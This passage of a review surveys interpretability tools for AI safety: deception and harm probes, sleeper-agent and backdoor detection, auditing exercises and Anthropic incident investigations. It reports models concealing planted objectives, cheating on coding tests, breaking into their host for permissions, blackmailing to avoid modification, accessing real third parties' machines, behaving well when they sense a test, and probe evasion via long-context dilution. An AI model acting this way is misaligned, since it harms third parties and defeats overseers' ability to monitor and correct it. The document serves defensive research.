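
Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. At a minute each, checking all the alarms would take almost 1,700 hours. On a test set with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the same detector would give 99 true alarms and one false alarm, so a balanced test would not reveal the problem.

A modest loss of accuracy on new data makes this much worse. Suppose the detector's scores for harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width. On the new data, harmless requests score half a standard deviation higher and harmful ones half a standard deviation lower. The AUROC falls only from 0.9995 to 0.995, which would still look excellent in most papers.

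| Data and threshold | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 99 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| New data, same threshold | 97 | 339,000 | 1 in 3,500 |
| New data, higher threshold | 91 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |

The developer can either check more than three times as many alarms or raise the threshold and miss nine harmful requests instead of one.

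A second check on the flagged requests would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first detector's. If it had the same accuracy on the original data, it would keep 98 of the true alarms and about 1,000 of the false ones, so roughly one alarm in 11 would be real. But two probes that both mistake role-play for deception will flag many of the same harmless conversations.

For half the alarms from a single detector to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below that, researchers would need to test the detector on about 300,000 harmless examples without a false alarm, but the Roleplaying dataset has only 742 examples in total.

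These figures depend on how rare the harm is. If one request in 100 were harmful, half of the original detector's alarms would be correct. But safety researchers worry most about rare harms, such as a model occasionally sabotaging its work while behaving well almost all the time.

### Failures that raise no alarm

A steering vector that stops working produces no error. Barez and colleagues point out that a monitor built on SAE features can also fail silently, missing dangerous activations when a feature no longer tracks its concept. Methods for removing knowledge from a model can also leave some of it accessible through untested prompts.

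Such a failure would be hard to notice with the detector in the example. Suppose harmful requests score one standard deviation lower on new data, while harmless ones score the same as before. The detector now catches 91 harmful requests instead of 99. Total alarms fall from 100,098 to 100,090, a change too small to stand out from ordinary variation. The developer would probably learn of the missed requests only from a separate check or from the harm they caused.

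Researchers can detect this kind of failure because their data is labelled. Kumar knew which MASK answers were lies, so he could see that a probe trained on instructed lies ranked the answers in the wrong order. A developer monitoring live conversations usually doesn't know which answers are lies, so they could miss the same failure.

### Not found and not there

Developers would like to be able to say that a model contains no mechanism for deception, but Barez and colleagues explain that a search can't easily support this claim. If researchers examine 30 per cent of a model's computation and find no deception circuit, one could still be in the other 70 per cent.

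Suppose that, before the search, there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has such a circuit. Suppose also that the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere and that the researchers would certainly recognise it. After the search finds nothing, the probability is

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) = 0.072

So the search lowers the probability only from 10 to 7.2 per cent. Covering 90 per cent of the computation would lower it to 1.1 per cent. Both figures are optimistic, because researchers can fail to recognise a circuit they have examined, and anything a model is under pressure to hide may be more likely to be in the part they don't examine. In practice, researchers can't measure what share of the computation they have covered.

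A search for deception can fail for reasons other than incomplete coverage. A safety team might check the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to harm and find that none contributes to deception, while a feature with a harmless description does. A circuit can be enough to produce the behaviour on the test prompts while other pathways produce it in other cases, as the backup heads did in the IOI circuit. A search that replaces part of the model with a transcoder may show only that the replacement has no deception circuit, because the replacement can produce the same outputs by a different method.

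Barez and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the search covered, for example that it found no deception circuit among the 10 per cent of nodes and edges with the highest attribution scores. That claim is accurate but much weaker than the one a developer wants. Behavioural testing has a similar limitation, since a model can pass every test and misbehave on a prompt that nobody tried. Interpretability was supposed to help with those cases, so it matters how many of the problems missed by testing it can find.

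### Probes for planted backdoors

To measure how often a method misses hidden behaviour, researchers need models in which they know what is hidden. Natural examples with a known cause are scarce, so researchers usually plant the behaviour themselves. They often call the result a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

The best-known early examples were sleeper agents, which Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to behave harmfully when a trigger appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) then built probes to predict when these models would "defect". They trained the probes on generic pairs in which someone asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous and it answers yes or no, without using any information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The direction that separated the two answers also separated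 defection from normal behaviour, with an AUROC above 0.99, and similar probes worked on several base models and triggers.

This was an encouraging result in 2024, and it was more impressive because the probe was trained on generic pairs rather than on the backdoor itself. But *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that simple probes may have been enough because the sleeper agents were too simplistic. They had been trained to switch between two sharply different ways of behaving. A model that developed a harmful goal gradually might have no such switch, and its activations before harmful and harmless actions might be much harder to separate.

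### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Later work found a more general reason why planted behaviour may be easy to detect. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. Twenty had learned false facts, such as incorrect advice on baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had learned to give bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

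They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in the activations of a middle layer:

δ = average of (h(fine-tuned) − h(original))

They interpreted δ by inserting it into a simple prompt to see which words the model associated with it, and by using it as a steering vector. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the associated words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling your risk to increase your returns.

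They then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and had it work out what the fine-tuning was for. After asking the models five questions, the agent identified the broad purpose in 91 per cent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. "Broad purpose" is a lenient standard, since naming the topic of the false facts was enough. On a stricter standard that required more of the details, the first agent scored 30 per cent and the chat-only agent 1 per cent.

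Minder and colleagues think the models overfit. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking-related words, whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the original model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, as one would expect if δ helped only with the fine-tuning data. The third model, a small Gemma, had changed so much in training that any replacement of this kind disrupted it.

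Ordinary chat training, which uses far more varied data, left little or no readable trace. Mixing general web text into the narrow data also removed most of the trace. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training, although the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the Llama model. A harmful tendency that emerged from broad training would therefore probably be harder to find than the planted ones.

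The traces could still be useful against one real threat, an open model that someone has fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful data. A defender with copies of both the original and the fine-tuned model might be able to detect the change, but the method offers little help with a flaw that was already in the original.

### Auditing exercises

An auditing exercise tests whether investigators can find a planted behaviour without being told what it is. In the best-known exercise, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and trained it not to reveal that objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective.

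This exercise is good evidence that an audit can succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to establish which tools are worth using. The auditors also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one.

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or opposing AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with conversations demonstrating it. They then trained every model to conceal its behaviour, using one of two methods. The weaker method only gave the model examples of answers without confessions, while the stronger one also penalised confessions.

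The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. It used another language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. The next two best tools also relied only on the model's outputs, and reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

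Five tools used the model's activations: SAEs, two kinds of steering vector, a "logit lens" (which converts activations in the middle of the model into predicted words) and an "activation oracle" (a language model trained to answer questions about activations). The table gives their average effect compared with chat alone.

| How the behaviour was planted | Concealment training | Change in success rate with internal tools |
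|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The internal tools clearly helped in only one of the four groups, which was also the easiest to audit. A developer who tested the tools only on models from that group would conclude that they work.

The pattern fits Minder and colleagues' explanation. Most of the models in which they found strong traces had also been trained on synthetic documents. In AuditBench, half of the training conversations were ordinary ones, added to keep the models normal on most topics. Mixing in unrelated data weakened the traces in the earlier study. This can't be the whole explanation, because the stronger concealment training also removed the advantage on document-trained models.

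The overall results differ from Minder and colleagues' 91 per cent partly because the tools used different information. Their agent was given the differences between the model's activations and those of the original, while the AuditBench tools examined only the audited model. An auditor looking for the effects of a recent change could compare the model before and after it, but if a flaw developed during the model's original training, there may be no clean version to compare.

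The agent could miss a fault even when it had access to relevant evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have. The agent wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate with this tool fell to 22.3 per cent.

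The tools also had clear successes. On the document-trained model with weaker concealment that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with the SAE and 14 with the activation oracle, but two of the behavioural tools reached 15. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that agents may need less help using such tools as they become more capable.

Other work also suggests that the training method strongly affects how easily tools can read a planted behaviour. This is the central claim of *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). *How to train your model organism* (2026) repeats that study's tests of two tools, an activation oracle and the logit lens. A language model that knows the planted behaviour judges how relevant each tool's output is, and the final score is the best result from the layers tested. This is a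 reasonable way to test whether the information is there, but a real auditor wouldn't know the behaviour and so couldn't tell which layer had given the most relevant output.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools that examine a model's internals on behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly real user conversations, and had an AI agent look for surprising answers. The agent then edited the prompts to find out what had caused those answers.

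In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a short program containing a function randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two inputs a and b, the error appeared in only one of 30. The model had apparently based its answers on the input names instead of the arithmetic.

The researchers turned such experiments into a prediction test. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, was given the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of the three improved its predictions about Gemma 3 27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

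The tools influenced the predictions, but the cases where they helped were offset by others where they misled the predictor or missed the relevant information. Their output usually included both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but almost never connected the two. The causal link appeared explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

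Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why similar tools do better on planted behaviour. If a model is hiding a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. That doesn't help in the programming example, where the cause is in the prompt along with many other possible causes.

Predicting the effect of an edit is different from discovering an unknown behaviour, so the test's result doesn't contradict the successes in AuditBench. The test also excluded tools that intervene on the model, including patching, which is better suited to causal questions. Changing the activations would have come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. Finally, every behaviour in the test had a cause that someone could find by editing the prompt. The hardest cases in security are those that no edit would resolve,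 such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested.

A common defence of these tools is that they suggest ideas for people to check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had done this, and in each one Opus could guess the same explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases can't settle whether the tools help investigators, but they show why a study of any such tool needs a comparison with an investigator who doesn't have it. Barez and colleagues regard making internal tools clearly useful to automated auditors as an unsolved problem.

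### The case against toy tests, and the reply

The complaint that researchers judge interpretability on easy cases predates all of these exercises. In a 2022 survey, Räuker and colleagues criticised the field for testing methods on toy problems and for judging explanations by whether they looked plausible. They wanted researchers to show that a method helped with useful tasks such as finding and fixing faults. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, developed the argument in a series of posts the following year.

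Auditing exercises partly address this criticism because they measure whether a tool helps someone find a fault, but the researchers still design the fault.

Security engineers also depend on simplified models, and Hall and colleagues defend the practice. Real systems are too complex to describe fully, so engineers write a threat model, which sets out what a system protects, against which attacks and under what conditions. It should state just as clearly what the system doesn't protect against. Hall and colleagues accept that an oversimplified model is dangerous when people don't understand its limits, but they think a model with stated limits is essential.

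Stating assumptions also makes it easier to respond when one proves false. After researchers broke SIDH, a cryptographic scheme, it was clear that the attack extended to SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have made good progress defining what their systems guarantee, but have paid less attention to what those systems don't guarantee.

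Hall and colleagues write about AI transparency in general, but their argument also applies to planted behaviour. For example, Minder and colleagues' method could come with a statement that it often identifies the topic of narrow fine-tuning when the original model is available, but is unreliable if the training data were varied. A developer could then use the method to check a model from an untrusted supplier without treating it as a general test for deception.

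The reply works less well for claims about natural deception. Cryptographers can often prove that a system is secure if a particular mathematical problem is hard, and other researchers can spend years trying to solve that problem. No similar argument connects a planted behaviour to a natural one. To infer that a tool would catch a naturally deceptive model, a developer has to assume that natural deception resembles the planted kind in whatever way the tool relies on. Stating this assumption is better than leaving it unstated, but doesn't make it more likely to be true.

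A tool's failure to find a behaviour that researchers planted in a model is usually more informative than its success. If it can't find a behaviour planted in a simple way, it probably won't find a subtler one, although strong concealment training might make some planted behaviours harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their training methods best represents future models, so they recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways. A tool that helped with all of these models would deserve more confidence than one that helped only with document-trained models, but researchers would still have tested it only on flaws they knew how to create.

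## How have interpretability methods performed in deployed systems?

Some of the evidence about interpretability now comes from deployed systems rather than from flaws that researchers created. Google runs probes on requests to its Gemini models, and Anthropic uses internal tools to investigate why its Claude models misbehave. The best-documented use is also one of the simplest, a probe that tries to recognise a malicious prompt before the model answers it.

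### Probes for malicious prompts

In many chat models, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts separate clearly. Several teams had proposed safety filters that use probes to detect this difference, and reported near-perfect accuracy. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether such probes detect harm or something that merely accompanies it in the training data. They used seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a simple classifier that read the last layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. It learned from at most 500 prompts from each of two datasets, one harmless and one malicious.

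Accuracy was above 98 per cent on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. The researchers then tested the probes on three datasets not used in training. The table shows results for five of the models, using probes trained on a harmless dataset, Alpaca, and a malicious one, BeaverTailsEval.

| Model | Held-out prompts | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
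| Gemma 3 4B | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

Every prompt in HarmBench is malicious, so an accuracy of 13 per cent means the probe missed 87 per cent of them. Probes trained on a different malicious dataset did worse, catching at most 7.5 per cent of HarmBench and 15.2 per cent of AdvBench. Using larger models did not improve the results.

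The probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, so their errors were mostly missed malicious prompts. They might still have scored malicious prompts higher than harmless ones on average, and a lower threshold would then have caught more of them. An AUROC could show this, but accuracy at a fixed threshold can't. Either way, the failure would matter in practice, because a developer with unlabelled traffic wouldn't know how far to lower the threshold.

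Wang, Wei and colleagues ran several tests to find out what the probes had learned. They began with a much cruder classifier that counts words and short phrases and doesn't use the model. It was 84 to 100 per cent accurate on held-out prompts, and usually above 95. Vocabulary alone is therefore almost enough to separate the datasets, though this doesn't show that the probes relied on it.

In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote malicious prompts to keep their structure but make the request harmless. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that were at least 98.6 per cent accurate on the original prompts flagged 63 to 92 per cent of the harmless versions as malicious. They also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of a set of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

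When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites to remove their original phrasing, the probes correctly accepted 83 to 100 per cent of them. Wang, Wei and colleagues take this to confirm that the probes had learned the phrasing of instructions. But the same kind of probe accepts most unfamiliar text, including most of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, so the probes may have accepted the paraphrases only because they were unfamiliar. Ruling this out would also require paraphrasing the harmful originals and checking that the probes still rejected them.

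Reading a different layer or using a more flexible classifier made little difference. Yet when the researchers asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5 per cent of the time, so they could tell the prompts apart even though the probes didn't pick this up. Part of the reason may be that a direct question makes a model form a judgement that it doesn't form when it only reads the prompt. Narrow training data is another likely cause, as it was for deception probes, and one that a developer can address.

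### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that a team at Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash already computes while processing a prompt, so they add almost no cost, whereas having a second language model of similar ability read every prompt could double the cost.

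Cyberattack requests are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary security work. The training data therefore included "hard negatives", which are harmless questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. It also included conversations that discuss security over several turns without becoming malicious. The training data was much more varied than the data in *False Sense of Security*. The final probe wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of the short hard negatives in the test set, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the 40 to 80 per cent above because the two studies used different questions.

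Kramár and colleagues trained their probes only on short prompts, but people also give Gemini whole libraries of code. To test the probes on long inputs, they built prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, some with an attack request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code. An ordinary linear probe, which averages its scores over all the tokens, missed 14 per cent of attacks in short prompts and 99 per cent of those in long ones.

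The arithmetic of averaging explains why. Suppose a probe calls a prompt an attack if its average score is above zero. A harmful request of 100 tokens that each score 2 has an average of 2. If someone adds 899,900 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1, the average becomes

(100 × 2 − 899,900 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −1

and the attack disappears into the code. An attention probe, which learns to give relevant tokens more weight, reduces the problem in principle. In practice it still missed 88 per cent of long attacks.

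Kramár and colleagues tried MultiMax, which uses the highest token score instead of an average. In the example, the score stays at 2 however much code surrounds the request. But a harmless prompt of the same length gives the probe 900,000 chances to make a mistake, and one mistake is enough for a false alarm. One version of MultiMax caught every long attack but also flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts.

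The design they selected computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. This prevents ordinary code elsewhere from diluting an attack and limits the influence of any single odd token. They found another good design with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test programs. The table compares these probes with Gemini models that were instructed to classify each prompt. "Rewritten attacks" are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro worked into a story. An automatic check confirmed that the answer would still be harmful.

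| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
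| Selected probe (windows) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also fixed the failure, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The new designs did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts. This is a good example of diagnosing and fixing a probe's failure to generalise, but it depended on knowing in advance that long prompts were a problem and having labelled examples to test the fix.

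The problems caused by the other changes in traffic remain largely unsolved. The selected probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and more than two-fifths of rewritten ones. It missed only 2.4 per cent of published jailbreaks, but an attacker can try many of them. The one classifier that missed fewer than 1 per cent did so by flagging 44 per cent of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

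The probe's weighted error is only 2.64 per cent despite these failures because the weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting is sensible for a product in which nearly all requests are harmless, but the weighted error is a poor measure of how the probe would perform against a determined attacker.

### Probes compared with language models

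Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. In the detailed results, Flash and Pro are slightly more accurate than the probes, although the paper in places describes its probes as more accurate than every language model tested. The margins of error are wide, so "comparable", which the paper uses elsewhere, is a fairer description. The probes are clearly more accurate than Flash Lite, mostly because Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks.

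Combining the probe with a language model worked best. In this cascade, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high and passes uncertain cases to the language model. When Flash received 8 per cent of the prompts, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The gain is plausible because the probe and Flash fail on different prompts. Flash missed 8.7 per cent of the published jailbreaks, compared with 2.4 per cent for the selected probe, but missed half as many rewritten attacks as the probe did. Most of the error bars overlap, however, so the ranking could change with a larger test set.

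A second stage also matters for false alarms. The selected probe flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts, which would mean 70,000 false alarms per 10 million harmless requests.

The random seed used in training also affected the results. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on a separate validation set. Choosing the seed this way usually lowered the weighted error by only about 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical seed, while replacing the linear probe with the best design lowered it by 3.9 points. For several designs, another seed would have done much better on the test data, but the validation results did not identify it.

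These results helped Google deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. The error rates, however, come from test sets. Some of the harmless prompts came from real users, with personal information removed. Experts selected and labelled the short attacks, and software generated the long and rewritten ones. The rate of missed attacks in live traffic would be much harder to measure because live traffic has no labels.

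A probe's weights work only for one layer of one model, so Google would probably have to train a new probe for each new Gemini model. The window design and the labelled data should be easier to reuse.

### Internal evidence in a system card

Anthropic has used interpretability for a different purpose, to explain what its models do in safety tests. It publishes some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses several examples from the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview.

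Anthropic put Mythos in situations that made cheating tempting, and the model behaved suspiciously well. This prompted an investigation into whether it behaved well because something in the situation had revealed that it was being tested.

Anthropic ran a linear probe for evaluation awareness during the experiments. By that measure, the model internally represented being in a test between 8 and 17 per cent of the time. To find out whether this affected the model's behaviour, the researchers suppressed that representation and repeated an automated audit.

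Suppressing the representation made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful system prompts and with misuse, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. This is better evidence than the probe reading because it suggests that the representation influences some of the behaviour the tests are supposed to measure. The evidence would be stronger if a comparison showed that suppressing an unrelated direction by the same amount has less effect.

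*The Story So Far* points out that nobody knows how much of the evaluation awareness the intervention removed. Suppose the model misbehaves in 2 per cent of tests, and suppression raises this to 3 per cent. If the effect is proportional and the intervention removed half of the awareness, removing all of it would give 4 per cent. If the intervention removed only a tenth, the figure would be 12 per cent. The observed result would be 3 per cent in both cases, so it can't show how often the model would misbehave when nothing suggests a test. The post also notes that Anthropic did not report whether suppression made the model less capable in other ways. Anthropic dealt with the original problem by designing less obvious tests, which was still a useful outcome.

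In another case from the same card, an intervention contradicted the natural reading of an SAE. Mythos had sometimes tried to break into the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. During these episodes, SAE features for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure were active. When Anthropic blocked the features for risk and unsafe code, the model became more aggressive rather than safer. The labels may have been accurate, but they didn't show how the model used these features, which was apparently to recognise that an action was dangerous and should be avoided.

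Research on emotions also shows that a finding from one experiment may not generalise. In one Anthropic experiment, a Claude model could prevent an unwelcome change to itself by blackmailing an employee. Strengthening a direction associated with desperation made blackmail more likely, and strengthening one for calm made it less likely. In Mythos, however, positive emotions tended to make destructive actions such as deleting important data more likely. The results are compatible, since calm and excitement are different, but they show that pleasant emotions don't always make a model safer.

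Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a tool much like the activation oracles in AuditBench, to examine a case in which Mythos had accidentally come across an answer key. The verbalizer's description included the idea that a very confident answer would look suspicious, and Mythos gave the correct answer with low confidence. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the worry about suspicion caused the low confidence. Verbalizers also tend to guess when they have little information.

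All of these are Anthropic's reports about its own model. Few outsiders can record a closed model's activations and repeat the analysis, and readers can't tell from a handful of successes how often the same tools produced nothing useful. When Anthropic published its circuit-tracing method, it did report a success rate of about one useful insight for every four prompts.

### Investigations of real incidents

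In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic investigated four cases in which Claude models caused harm by gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside company. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

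Anthropic found the incidents by searching text. An AI agent's search of roughly 141,000 transcripts led to three of the cases. That search had overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, where Anthropic found the fourth case in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them by looking for signs such as public internet addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The second search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

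Text was enough here because internet access leaves visible traces, but motives are harder to establish. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes how Anthropic approached the fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried eight times to end the task. It then found a third party's machine, used a password from a file to gain administrator access, and viewed one person's private information.

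Anthropic wanted to know whether the model had understood that the victim was real. The model considered this possibility in only 1 per cent of the sections of its written reasoning. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, the model described the machine as a target built for the exercise 79 per cent of the time and as a real machine that was part of the exercise 21 per cent of the time, so it never identified the victim as an unrelated organisation.

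This evidence comes from what the model wrote, and a model's later answers may not reflect what influenced it during the attack. Activations recorded on the original transcript could help determine what did influence it, which is why Anthropic's interpretability team has become involved in such investigations.

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), also by Anthropic, describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave Mythos 5 a challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

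These cases have received more outside scrutiny than the examples in the system card. AISI reported its incident before Anthropic did, and Anthropic published its assessment alongside an independent report on AISI's website. SC Media reports that Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of the four earlier incidents. Outside investigators can check Anthropic's account against the transcripts, but they would also need access to the model's internals to check a claim about what the activations represent.

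Interpretability methods are easier to use for investigating incidents than for monitoring. Investigators already know that something went wrong, and they have the model and the transcript. They can rerun the episode with changes to the prompt or the activations. A wrong explanation from a tool usually delays them, whereas a monitor that misclassifies an attack lets it through.

An investigation can also succeed without producing a finding that generalises. An explanation of why Opus 4.6 attacked a particular machine only has to be right about that model and that episode. Anthropic stated that many of the behaviours it described had changed considerably between model generations. Investigators can reuse the procedure on the next model, including the probes' training data and the causal checks, but they have no good reason to assume that the same behaviour will have the same cause.

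### Two teams change direction

The two best-known industrial interpretability teams have both moved towards uses of this kind. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering", the attempt to work out a network's mechanisms in full, to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team planned to work on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well and where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and to measure progress by experiment.

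The team had already given SAEs a lower priority after ordinary probes outperformed them at detecting harmful intent. The Gemini probes are an example of the new approach, and five of the eight people who wrote the announcement also worked on them. Researchers can see when a method fails at a task such as detecting attacks because they have labelled examples, but they have no known correct answer to check a complete explanation of Gemini against.

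Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that it now gives more attention to work it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The priorities include monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

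Lindsey's reasons include the need for investigations like those above, but the most important one for monitoring is that newer models' written reasoning may reveal less. Developers currently learn a lot by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, developers will need tools that read activations.

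This increases the need for such tools but does not make them more reliable. It may also make them harder to test, because written reasoning is one of the few independent records researchers can check a probe or a verbalizer against.

Developers could also damage these tools by using them carelessly in training. Suppose a company penalises a model whenever a probe detects dishonesty. Training can lower the penalty by making the model more honest or by moving its representation of dishonesty to a direction the probe doesn't read. *The Story So Far* adds that if developers suppress a concept after training, the model can often reach the same result through related concepts. Blocking all of those would damage its other abilities.

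### The case for full explanations

Part of the case for continuing the older programme is what partial tools can't provide. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says that developers who really understood a model could switch off the parts responsible for cheating or deception, find the exact reason for a strange answer, and watch the deployed model for signs of deception or a jailbreak as it runs.

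Anthropic's attempt to make Mythos safer by blocking its security-risk features supports this argument. Anthropic had identified relevant features but didn't know how later parts of the model used them, so blocking them had the opposite of the intended effect. With a more complete account of the model, Anthropic might have predicted this. Full explanations would also help support claims that something is absent from a model, which a partial search can't do.

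The essay compares today's AI to the steam engine, which people built and used long before thermodynamics explained it. On this view, the lack of a theory is normal for a new technology and doesn't mean that one is impossible. The comparison is less reassuring for security because an AI system, unlike a steam engine, could behave well only when it is being tested, and detecting this may require a theory of how the system works.

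Optimism about interpretability grew in October 2026, when Cammarata claimed that most neurons in language models have one main meaning. According to *I Can See Everything*, a review on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, some OpenAI employees from outside the field called it a historic moment, while interpretability researchers tended to describe the work as merely fine. The review itself considers the work an important advance that makes some tasks easier but doesn't show that anyone will soon solve interpretability. *The Beauty of Something Grown* is also hopeful, but quotes a warning from Chris Olah, a founder of the field who now works at Anthropic, that much of a network may remain "unobservable dark matter".

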